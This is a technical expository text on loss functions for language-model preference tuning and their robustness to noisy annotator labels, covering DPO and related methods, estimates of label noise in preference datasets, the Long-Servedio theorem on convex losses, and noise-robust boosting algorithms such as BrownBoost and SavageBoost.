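# Non-convex surrogate losses for preference tuning and their robustness to noisy labels

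## Preference tuning as classification of response pairs

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model to write responses that people like better. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and it has usually learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers then collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label from an annotator (a person or another language model) marking one response as preferred. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model fits these labels.

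Some labels are wrong, and the shape of the loss determines how much a wrong label can change the model. Most methods use a convex loss, whose penalty keeps growing as the model disagrees more strongly with a label. Classification researchers had already developed non-convex losses for mislabelled data, and some of these have penalties that level off.

### From a comparison to a margin

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

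P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response is preferred 50% of the time. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% if it is 3. So even if the model's assumptions hold, some labels favour the worse response, mostly when the rewards are close.

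In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the rewards r with a separate network, the reward model, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. They then train the language model, called the policy, to earn high reward. A penalty weighted by a factor beta (β) keeps the policy close to a reference policy, normally the same model before preference tuning.

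Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate network. The best policy π for the penalised objective has a closed form, with π₀ as the reference policy:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so it has far too many terms to compute. But solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and the Z term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), is the implicit reward of a response. The margin z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises −log σ(z), which equals log(1 + e^(−z)).

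Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference policy assigns a log-probability of −40 to the preferred response and −38 to the rejected one. After some training, the policy assigns them −35 and −43. The log-ratios are then +5 and −5, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and the margin is 1.0. The modelled probability of this label is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The loss was 0.69 at the start, when the policy and reference were identical and every margin was zero. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of −1.0 and a loss of 1.31.

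The margin measures movement away from the reference policy. If training had shifted the two log-probabilities only to −39 and −38.5, the margin would be positive (0.15), but the policy would still be more likely to generate the rejected response.

### Classifying a pair

A binary classifier maps features to a number whose sign is its prediction, +1 or −1. The product of that number and the true label, called the margin, is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that reward modelling has this form. The features are the ordered pair of responses (y₁, y₂), the output is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂, and the label is +1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and −1 otherwise.

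Swapping the two responses flips both the label and the sign of the output, so the margin stays the same. The two classes, "first response better" and "second response better", therefore differ only in the order of the responses. This symmetry is unusual in classification. Spam and legitimate mail, for example, are different kinds of message.

The natural aim is to make few mistakes. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines the risk of a preference-tuned model by counting 0 for a comparison with a positive margin and 1 for any other. This count is flat except for a jump at zero, so its gradient cannot guide training. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a function ℓ(z) of the margin with a useful slope. Tang and colleagues' framework, GPO, allows any such function as the loss and matches the methods then in use to textbook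 classification losses.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Preference-tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − z))² | none |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none |

SLiC is Sequence Likelihood Calibration, whose original version also has a supervised term that the table leaves out. IPO, or Identity Preference Optimization, comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their worry was overconfidence. If every label on a pair favours the same response, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy stops working at any value of β. This happens easily. Even where 80% of people prefer a response,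 a handful of labels may all point the same way. The squared loss gives the margin a target and charges for overshooting it. (Some authors put the target at 1/2 instead of 1, a difference that a change of β absorbs.)

The last row, the Savage loss, is the most relevant to mislabelled data. Tang and colleagues present all the losses in their list as convex, but the Savage loss, which comes from work on boosting with outliers, is not. It never rises above 1, and its slope is steepest at a margin of about −0.69 and flattens as the margin becomes more negative. On a summarisation task judged by another language model, models trained with each of the six losses performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more. This is weak evidence for or against robustness, because Tang and colleagues did not vary the share of wrong labels.

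### Properties of a loss

The arguments over which loss copes best with wrong labels turn largely on six properties.

| Property | Meaning | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | the slope never decreases as z grows | logistic | Savage |
| Strongly convex | the curvature never falls below a fixed positive constant | squared (curvature 2 everywhere) | logistic (curvature fades to 0 at both ends) |
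| Lipschitz | the slope never exceeds a fixed constant in size | logistic (at most 1) | squared |
| Bounded | the loss stays below a fixed ceiling however negative z becomes | Savage (ceiling 1) | logistic |
| Classification-calibrated | minimising the expected loss on a pair gives the more probable label | hinge | perceptron, max(0, −z) |
| Proper | the minimiser recovers the probability of the label | logistic | hinge |

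No useful loss is both convex and bounded, so limiting the loss from any single comparison requires a non-convex function. If a convex loss slopes downwards at some point, it is at least as steep everywhere to the left, so it grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative.

A convex loss with a well-defined slope at zero is calibrated if that slope is negative. Tang and colleagues impose this condition on their family of losses. The perceptron loss is not calibrated because a margin of zero minimises it whenever both labels are possible, so the minimiser favours neither response.

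Properness is a stronger condition, because minimising a proper loss must recover the probability that a response is preferred, as well as which response that is. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, the expected logistic loss is lowest at z = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and σ(0.85) gives back the 70%. The expected hinge loss is lowest at z = 1 whether the majority is 70% or 95%, so its minimum identifies the preferred response but not the size of the majority. A bounded loss can still be proper. The Savage loss is an example, since it equals (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of the predicted probability. Losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, called symmetric losses, have special properties when labels are flipped at random.

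### Kinds of mislabelling

The flip rate ε is the share of comparisons with a reversed label. Two datasets with the same ε can differ a good deal in which labels are wrong.

Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability, roughly as happens when a tired annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button. Under asymmetric noise, the probability depends on the true class, as when annotators miss a lot of spam but rarely mark legitimate mail as spam. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this distinction disappears for preference data, since swapping the two responses in a pair turns one class into the other.

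That is right as long as the order of the responses is arbitrary. Annotators can be sensitive to order. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the model Claude-v1, judging pairs of deliberately similar answers, favoured whichever came first in 75% of cases. If the developers shuffle the order, a bias like this averages out into a single flip rate, but if they always show one system's answers first, the errors favour that system.

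In difficulty-dependent mislabelling, labels are wrong most often when the two responses are close in quality. Im and Li model this by drawing the label that favours the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true difference in reward and ω sets the level of uncertainty. At ω = 1, the label is wrong 38% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 5% of the time when it is 3. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader notion of instance-dependent noise, where the error probability may be any function of the prompt and response.

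In adversarial mislabelling, an attacker chooses which labels to reverse to do the most harm, up to a set number, rather than reversing them with a fixed probability. The attacker can reverse the labels of the clearest comparisons, which difficulty-dependent noise rarely affects.

At ω = 1 the difficulty-dependent model is the Bradley-Terry model, so one author can count a label as noise while another treats it as ordinary data. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a label noisy whenever it contradicts a "gold" reward model, and they report how much randomness it takes to reach each noise rate. By their figures, an annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using the gold model's scores, would give noisy labels for between 20% and 25% of pairs in a dataset of Reddit post summaries and just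 under 30% in a dataset of helpfulness dialogues. The logistic loss is designed for labels of this kind, and with enough of them it recovers the true differences in reward.

### How noisy preference data are

The usual estimate is that 20 to 40% of comparisons are noisy. Gao and colleagues compiled it from six earlier works. Liang and colleagues repeat it, but they cite the same six works and Gao and colleagues' paper, so they add no independent evidence for it.

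The only entry in that compilation on human annotators lists 19 to 37% of crowd workers' labels as noisy, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. But the annotators in that study were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the study treats as experts. Two of them agreed on 81% of votes when ties were excluded and on 63% when ties counted as a third option. The 19% and 37% are therefore rates of disagreement between annotators, and nobody had checked the votes against a correct answer. The remaining entries concern AI judges (15 to about 41%) and reward models (21 to 37%). At least some of these are also rates of disagreement with human labels, so they include any inconsistency in those labels.

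Even if every comparison has a right answer, the rate at which two annotators disagree overstates how often each is wrong. If each errs independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 19% disagreement implies an error rate of about 11% each. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites two further agreement rates. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% on the same assumptions. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. That would put the crowd workers' error rate near 25% if the researchers erred just as often, and at 37% if the researchers were never wrong. Disagreement can also understate error if annotators tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two annotators who both wrongly prefer the longer answer will agree.

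Many disagreements involve no mistake. Azar and colleagues define the true preference as a probability over people, so a minority vote is a fair sample from it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, over 75% involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. The samples were small, but reasonable people differ on most of the causes they list.

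Individual annotators are also inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of those gaps may be deliberate, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

Other researchers let software find the suspect labels. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels which a trained model's predictions contradict, on five datasets:

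| Dataset | Annotator | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | human and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | human | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | human | 39.0% |
| SHP | human | 47.8% |

The flag rates vary too widely to be explained by human carelessness. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate sample with its own score. In comparison data, whether a response wins depends on the response it was paired with, so a model that scores each one alone will contradict many correct labels. The flag rate near 48% for SHP therefore probably reflects the flagging method more than the quality of the labels. Wang and colleagues used a different method and arrived at about 25% for HH-RLHF.

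These estimates can't be checked directly because, as *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) notes, preference data have no ground truth. A reasonable estimate is that two judges disagree on 20 to 40% of pairs. If a wrong label is one the annotator would take back, the agreement figures are consistent with an error rate nearer 10 to 25%, with a lot of variation between datasets.

The gap matters because additional label noise does more damage at higher flip rates. Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on labels they had deliberately corrupted. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate against the untuned model by less than ten points, but above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

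## Why random label flips can defeat convex losses

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that random label flips can leave a linear model trained with a convex loss no better than a coin toss, on data that the same model would classify perfectly if the labels were clean. This is surprising because symmetric noise seems like the easiest kind of mislabelling to handle. If every label flips with a probability of 10%, correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one for every kind of comparison, so one would expect the errors to cancel out.

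### The theorem

The result comes from research on boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones. The best-known booster, AdaBoost, minimises the exponential loss and often does badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that exponential penalties give mislabelled examples too much weight, so researchers tried convex losses with milder penalties, such as the logistic loss in LogitBoost. Long and Servedio (2010) showed in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that no choice of convex loss removes the problem.

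The theorem has three conditions:

- The loss ℓ(z) is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative, slopes downwards at z = 0 and approaches zero as z grows. The logistic and exponential losses qualify.
- The model is linear. Its score is a weighted sum of the features, with no constant term.
- The flip rate ε lies strictly between 0 and 1/2.

For every such loss and flip rate ε, there is a set of four examples that some linear model classifies perfectly, but the weights that minimise the expected loss under random flips misclassify two of them. The expected loss counts each example twice, with weight 1 − ε for the correct label and ε for the reversed label. It therefore doesn't depend on which labels happen to be flipped in a particular sample, and more data of the same kind would not help.

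The dataset in this theorem is chosen after the loss and the flip rate and may depend on both, so the theorem does not imply that flips ruin every dataset, or even most of them. The theorem applies beyond boosting because it describes the minimum of the loss. Any method that reaches that minimum, including ordinary logistic regression, fails in the same way.

### The example, worked through

All four examples have two features and a positive label. We can read each example as a comparison of two responses, with the better one first, where the features are the differences in, say, accuracy and length. The number g is small and positive.

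| Comparison | Copies | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Close, better response shorter | 2 | g | −g | g(w₁ − w₂) |
| Close, better response longer | 1 | g | 5g | g(w₁ + 5w₂) |

The model's reward is w₁ times accuracy plus w₂ times length. In all four comparisons the more accurate response is better, so a reward based only on accuracy (w₁ positive, w₂ = 0) ranks all four correctly. If w₂ exceeds w₁, the model gets both copies of the second comparison wrong.

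Now take the logistic loss and a flip rate of 10%. A comparison with margin z has an expected loss of 0.9 log(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^z). The slope of this is σ(z) − 0.9, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = 0.9, at z = log 9 ≈ 2.2. Write a for the margin of the close comparisons with the shorter winner and b for the margin of the one with the longer winner. At the minimum the slopes must cancel for each weight:

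for w₁: (σ(w₁) − 0.9) + 2g(σ(a) − 0.9) + g(σ(b) − 0.9) = 0

for w₂: 2(σ(a) − 0.9) = 5(σ(b) − 0.9)

If g is tiny, the terms multiplied by g in the first equation hardly matter, and w₁ is near 2.2. w₁ then contributes only gw₁ to the close comparisons, which is also negligible, so a ≈ −gw₂ and b ≈ 5gw₂. When gw₂ = 0.19, the left side of the second equation is −0.895 and the right side is −0.894. So w₂ is about 0.19/g, which grows without limit as g shrinks.

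At g = 0.01, solving both equations exactly gives w₁ = 2.32 and w₂ = 18.8. The margins are 2.32 for the clear comparison, −0.165 for each of the two copies and 0.96 for the last. The trained reward therefore ranks both copies wrongly and gets only 50% of the comparisons right. It weights length about eight times as heavily as accuracy, although accuracy alone explains every correct label.

The clear comparison causes the problem by keeping w₁ low. With w₁ near 2.3, accuracy gives each close comparison a margin of only 0.023, and larger margins would lower the loss. Changing w₂ is the easy way to enlarge them. The comparison with the longer winner pulls w₂ up with a strength of 5g, while the two copies together pull it down with a strength of 2g, so w₂ rises until the pulls balance.

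Raising w₁ instead would fix everything, but the flipped labels make that expensive. These are the summed losses at g = 0.01:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Errors | Loss, clean labels | Expected loss, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 0 of 4 | 0.94 | 11.24 |
| (2.32, 18.8) | 2 of 4 | 1.97 | 2.27 |

The flipped copy of the clear comparison contributes 10 of the 11.24. Smaller weights don't solve the problem, because any weights that classify all four comparisons correctly give an expected loss of at least about 2.35.

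With clean labels the conflict disappears. Multiplying the weights (100, 0) by ten reduces the loss from 0.94 to less than 0.001. Any misclassified example adds at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total loss, so weights with a lower total loss classify every example correctly. Clean data has no best set of weights because, as Long and Servedio (2021) point out in *The perils of being unhinged*, the loss on separable data keeps falling as the weights grow. Flips create a minimum at finite weights, and in this example it is in the wrong place.

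As w₁ grows, the correctly labelled copies of the clear comparison stop pulling it up, because their loss flattens out at large positive margins. The flipped copies keep pulling it down, because a convex loss is at least as steep at any negative margin as it is at zero. A non-convex loss can also flatten at large negative margins, and Long and Servedio note that their proof does not cover boosters that use such a loss.

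### How far the theorem reaches

The example needs very close comparisons. For the logistic loss at a flip rate of 10%, the minimiser gets the two copies wrong only if g is below about 0.057. At 30% the threshold rises to 0.079, and at 1% it falls to 0.0085. So when g = 0.01, the minimiser gets the copies wrong at a flip rate of 10% but not at 1%. The theorem covers every flip rate only because its examples can use closer comparisons when flips are rarer. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate some amount of noise that depends on g.

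They also looked for the failure in a less contrived setting, with 21 features that each take the value +1 or −1. They generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples each, in which a simple majority vote over the features gives every correct label, and then flipped 10% of the labels. After 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly at negative margins. The majority vote would have had a training error of about 10%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on real-valued features, but these datasets still follow the pattern of the four-point example, so they don't show how often it occurs in natural data.

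Two common forms of regularisation, capping the sum of the absolute weights and stopping early, do not prevent this failure. For any cap fixed in advance, Long and Servedio construct a dataset on which the capped booster misclassifies nearly half the examples. Rotating the four points makes the first round of boosting reach the bad minimum, so stopping early cannot avoid it.

The early-stopping argument depends on boosters changing one weight at a time. Gradient descent changes all the weights together and does better here. Starting from zero, its first step at g = 0.01 points in the direction (1.03, 0.03), which classifies all four comparisons correctly, and w₂ overtakes w₁ only later. A strong penalty on the squared weights works for a similar reason. It keeps every margin near zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with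 Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that such a penalty makes most convex losses tolerate symmetric flips. But this only means that the classifier does no worse than it would with clean labels, and a heavily penalised classifier can be poor even then.

Several convex losses fall outside the theorem, some only on a technicality. The hinge loss is excluded because its derivative jumps at the kink, but on the same four comparisons at g = 0.01 its minimiser is (1, 19.8), which makes the same two errors. The squared loss is excluded because it rises again at large margins, but it gets the same two copies wrong even with clean labels. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is excluded because it falls below zero without limit, and it classifies all four comparisons correctly.

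### Blaming the loss or the model

Many later authors summarised the theorem as "convex losses are not robust to label noise". Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, collected dozens of such citations and found that almost none mentioned that the theorem concerns linear models. They argue that the failure comes from the combination of loss, algorithm and model, and that changing the model is enough to remove it.

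To show this, they designed a booster, ModaBoost, that can train several kinds of model with the same convex losses. They tested it on the four-point data with four losses, including the logistic, and a range of values of g. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers recovered the right labels every time, while linear models failed as the theorem predicts, falling to 50% accuracy once g was small enough.

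Under 10% flips, the logistic loss of each comparison is lowest at a margin of 2.2. A model that can set the four margins separately gives every comparison that margin, for a total expected loss of 1.30 and no errors. The linear model can't do this because it has only two weights. At g = 0.01 and w₁ = 2.2, the copies with the shorter winner would need w₂ = −218, while the comparison with the longer winner would need w₂ = +44. Long and Servedio similarly argued that a linear model has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas a model without that restriction could make the loss equally small for all errors. They also noted that boosters that build branching programs, a relative of decision trees, classify the four points perfectly despite the flips.

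The four-point data are a very easy test for richer models, though. Every label is positive, so a tree with no branches gets them right by always predicting "positive". Van Rooyen and colleagues observe that adding a constant term to the linear model has the same effect.

With preference data, a reward model cannot avoid this failure by adding a constant term to the margin. Such a term would favour whichever response came first, but the margin is a difference between two rewards, so any constant cancels. A reward that is linear in fixed features therefore meets the theorem's condition on the model exactly. Avoiding the failure would require better features or a reward that is non-linear in them.

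The published version of the reply, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), goes further. It attributes the result to linear models and concludes that neither losses nor algorithms are to blame. That conclusion is too strong, because a different loss also fixes the example, even with a linear model. The more careful 2022 version warns against blaming the model alone and accepts that someone who wants a linear model, perhaps for its simplicity, may have to give up convexity.

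### What flips do to label probabilities

There is a more general argument for flexible models, and it doesn't depend on any particular dataset. Let p be the probability that a clean label favours response A over response B. After symmetric flips, a label favours A either because it favoured A and did not flip, or because it favoured B and did:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). As long as ε is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, but closer to one half. With a flip rate of 20%, a 70% majority becomes 62%.

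The flips therefore don't change which label is more probable, and minimizing a classification-calibrated loss leads to the more probable label. So a model that can assign any score to any comparison, trained with any calibrated loss on unlimited data, makes the same choices as it would with clean labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved this in 2015. The result covers the logistic loss of DPO and the hinge loss of SLiC as well as non-convex losses. Mansour and colleagues use the same formula for decision trees, where p is the share of positive examples in a leaf.

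The flips leave the choices unchanged but distort the probabilities. Minimizing a proper loss recovers the probability of the observed labels, which is now p′. In the example with the 70% majority, the best margin under the logistic loss falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, prove that every convex proper loss has this defect. They add that some non-convex losses, such as the Savage loss, are strictly proper and share it. A developer who wants the true strength of a preference has to correct for the flip rate, whether or not the loss is convex.

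### Flexible models and finite data

Symmetric flips can still matter in preference tuning, even though large language models are far more flexible than a two-weight linear model. The guarantee for flexible models assumes that p′ can be determined from the training data for every comparison. Preference datasets often contain just one label per comparison, which may be wrong and is not enough to determine p′.

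A model so flexible that nothing it learns from one comparison affects another would fit whatever label each comparison received. At a flip rate of 10%, it would be wrong on 10% of its training comparisons if each had one label, 2.8% if each used the majority vote of three labels, and 0.9% with five. Nothing it learned would help it on new comparisons. With the logistic loss, it would also keep growing more confident in the wrong labels, and Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent this overconfidence.

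In practice, a model averages out flips by treating similar comparisons alike, so nine correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. But this also restricts the model, and such restrictions make the Long-Servedio failure possible. To avoid this failure, Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between using a richer model, which needs more data, and using a non-convex loss, which is harder to minimise. They add that a non-convex loss is not necessarily robust just because the theorem does not apply to it, and they give evidence that some non-convex losses still fail with linear models.

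A developer's exposure to this failure depends on which parts of the model they train. If they freeze the language model and train only a final linear layer to produce the reward, the model is linear in fixed features and the theorem applies directly. If they train all the weights, as in ordinary DPO, the features change too and the theorem no longer applies. This doesn't show that full training is safe, because Mansour and colleagues leave open whether equally stark failures exist for other combinations of loss, algorithm and model that matter in practice.

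## Boosting with non-convex losses

Boosting algorithms build a weighted vote of simple rules in rounds. In each round, a simple learning method called the base learner looks for a rule that does slightly better than chance on the training examples, such as "positive if the third feature exceeds 0.5". The algorithm adds this rule to the vote, then reweights the examples so that the base learner focuses next on those the vote still gets wrong. The margin z is again the label times the score, which here is the weighted vote.

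### The slope of the loss as a weight

The example weights follow from the loss, as Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, explains. Suppose the algorithm adds a small amount of a new rule to the vote. The margin rises slightly on examples where the rule agrees with the label and falls slightly on the others, and the loss on each example changes in proportion to its slope at the current margin. The total loss therefore falls fastest for the rule that agrees best with the labels when each example has the weight

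w(z) = −ℓ′(z).

The negative derivative of the loss with respect to the margin z is e^(−z) for AdaBoost's exponential loss and 1/(1 + e^z) for LogitBoost's logistic loss. For the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)², it is 2e^z/(1 + e^z)³.

| Margin | Exponential | Logistic | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 148 | 0.99 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.025 |

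Only the ratios within a column matter, because boosting algorithms rescale the weights to sum to one. An example at a margin of −5 gets 148 times the weight of an example at a margin of zero under the exponential loss, twice the weight under the logistic loss, and about a twentieth of the weight under the Savage loss. If its label is wrong, AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, will try to fit it for many rounds.

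The logistic weight never exceeds 1, which explains why LogitBoost usually tolerates wrong labels better than AdaBoost. Li and Bradic (2015) argue in *Boosting in the presence of outliers* that a cap is not enough to remove outliers, and that the weight must become small at large negative margins, which only a non-convex loss allows.

An example may have a large negative margin because its label is wrong, or because the ensemble does not yet classify that kind of example correctly. Freund's algorithms deal with this by making each example's weight depend partly on how much training remains.

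### A fixed number of rounds

The earliest of these algorithms, boost-by-majority (1995), fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every rule one vote. It assumes that each rule will be right about an example with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ is a small advantage over guessing. The potential of an example, which serves as its loss, is then the probability that the final vote will get it wrong, given its current lead and the rounds left. At the end the potential is 1 if the lead is negative and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

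potential now = (1/2 + γ) × (potential if the lead rises by one) + (1/2 − γ) × (potential if it falls by one).

The weight of an example is how much the next vote changes this probability. If each rule is right 60% of the time and 11 rounds are left, an example with as many correct votes as incorrect ones gets a weight of 0.20, one that is two votes behind gets 0.25, and one that is six behind gets 0.12. An example twelve votes behind gets zero, because even eleven correct votes would not give it a majority. With three rounds left, an example only four votes behind also gets zero.

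So the same example can matter a lot early in training and not at all later. Freund calls this "giving up" on an example. The algorithm counts it as one of the final errors and concentrates on examples whose classification the remaining votes could still change.

### BrownBoost and RobustBoost

Boost-by-majority is impractical because it requires γ in advance and can't give better rules a larger vote. Freund (2001) removed both restrictions in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* by letting each round's contribution become infinitesimally small. An example's lead then moves like a particle in Brownian motion, hence the name BrownBoost. The algorithm fixes a total time, c, instead of a number of rounds, and how much of that time each round uses depends on how good the new rule is.

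A run of BrownBoost goes as follows:

1. The user picks a target training error ε, which determines c. A smaller target gives a larger budget.
2. With s the time left, each example gets the weight e^(−(z + s)²/c).
3. The base learner finds a rule that agrees with the labels better than chance under these weights.
4. The algorithm solves two equations for the size of the rule's vote and the time it uses. After the step, the new rule must do no better than chance under the updated weights, and the total potential of all examples must be the same as before.
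5. The algorithm updates the margins, subtracts the time used, and starts another round unless no time is left.

The weight is a bell curve in the margin z, with its peak at z = −s, where s is the time left. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets* (McDonald, Hand and Eckley) gives a formula for c, which yields c ≈ 1.35 for a target error of 10%. With this value, examples at margins of 0 and −2 both have a weight of 0.48 when one unit of time is left. When 0.1 units are left, the weight is 0.99 at a margin of 0 and 0.07 at a margin of −2.

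Keeping the total potential constant ties the budget to the target error. In BrownBoost, an example's potential is half of 1 − erf((z + s)/√c), where erf is the error function. With c = 1.35, every example starts at a margin of zero with a potential of 0.05. When time runs out, every misclassified example has a potential of at least 0.5. If the average is still 0.05, at most 10% of the examples can be misclassified.

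AdaBoost is the special case with a target error of zero. At the start, when s = c, the weight equals e^(−c) · e^(−2z) · e^(−z²/c). The first factor is the same for all examples, so it cancels when the algorithm normalizes the weights. As c grows, the last factor tends to 1, leaving e^(−2z), which is AdaBoost's weight with a rescaled margin. This weight keeps increasing as the margin becomes more negative, so an algorithm that allows no training errors continues to focus on the examples it misclassifies most badly.

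RobustBoost, from Freund's 2009 paper, aims for a margin of at least θ rather than just a positive one, because theory links large training margins to fewer errors on new data. It weights examples by a bell curve over their margins, and the curve's centre and width change as the algorithm's time variable runs from 0 to 1. With Freund's final width of 0.1, the curve narrows from a width of about 2.5 while its centre moves from a negative margin up to θ. If θ is zero, an example at a margin of −0.5 ends with about four millionths of the weight of an example at zero. RobustBoost also shrinks all existing margins slightly in each round, since otherwise it could reach any θ just by scaling up the whole vote.

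### Deriving the Savage loss

The Savage loss, introduced in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), stays fixed during training. Researchers normally pick a loss first, then work out which score minimises its expected value for each label probability and how much expected loss remains at that minimum. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos instead chose these two functions first and derived the loss from them. The loss is named after the statistician Leonard Savage, who studied how to reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities.

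Let p be the true probability of a positive label and q the predicted one. For a fixed q, the expected loss is a straight line in p, running from the loss on a negative label at p = 0 to the loss on a positive label at p = 1. Let C(p) be the smallest expected loss possible at each p. If the loss is proper, predicting q is optimal when p = q, so the line touches the curve C there and lies on or above it everywhere else. It is the tangent to C at q. Reading off its height at p = 1 gives

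loss on a positive label = C(q) + (1 − q)C′(q).

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos chose C(q) = q(1 − q), the shape that belongs to the squared loss. Its slope is 1 − 2q, so the formula gives

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)².

This is the squared error of the predicted probability. If the model predicts a 70% chance that the label is positive, the loss is 0.09 when the label is positive and 0.49 when it is negative.

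Turning the score z into a probability with q = σ(z), as in logistic regression, makes the loss (1 − q)² equal to 1/(1 + e^z)². This loss is bounded because a squared error between two numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. It is proper because the expected loss, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², has slope 2(q − p) in q and so is lowest at q = p. But it is not symmetric, because the sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = (1 − q)² + q² rises from 0.5 at a margin of zero toward 1 at large margins in either direction.

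The logistic loss is −log q with the same sigmoid, and its weight is 1 − q. The Savage loss multiplies this weight by 2q(1 − q). This factor is largest when the model gives both labels equal probability and approaches zero when the model is confident, whether or not its prediction matches the label.

Papers scale the loss differently. The original loss is 1/(1 + e^(2v))², so its margin v corresponds to z = 2v, and it is steepest at v ≈ −0.35, or z ≈ −0.69. Tang and colleagues leave out the 2 and multiply the log-ratios by β. The factor of 2 makes no real difference in preference tuning because doubling β has the same effect, but β values from papers with different conventions are not comparable. One setting of Hölder-DPO, a robust variant of DPO, gives the same loss.

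Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos concluded that the convexity of a loss does not matter, because the expected loss is convex in the predicted probability. Their conclusion holds when the model can set each example's probability separately. When the same weights determine the probabilities for several examples, as in a linear model or a neural network, the total loss may not be convex in those weights.

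### The original tests of SavageBoost

To test the loss, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos built a booster, SavageBoost, and compared it with three others on ten small datasets, mostly medical. They used five-fold validation, allowed each method 50 rounds, and contaminated up to 40% of the data with outliers. These are the average errors:

| Method | No outliers | 5% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
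| SavageBoost | 19.2% | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| LogitBoost | 21.0% | 22.0% | 31.7% |
| RealBoost | 24.0% | 25.3% | 33.2% |
| AdaBoost | 24.6% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

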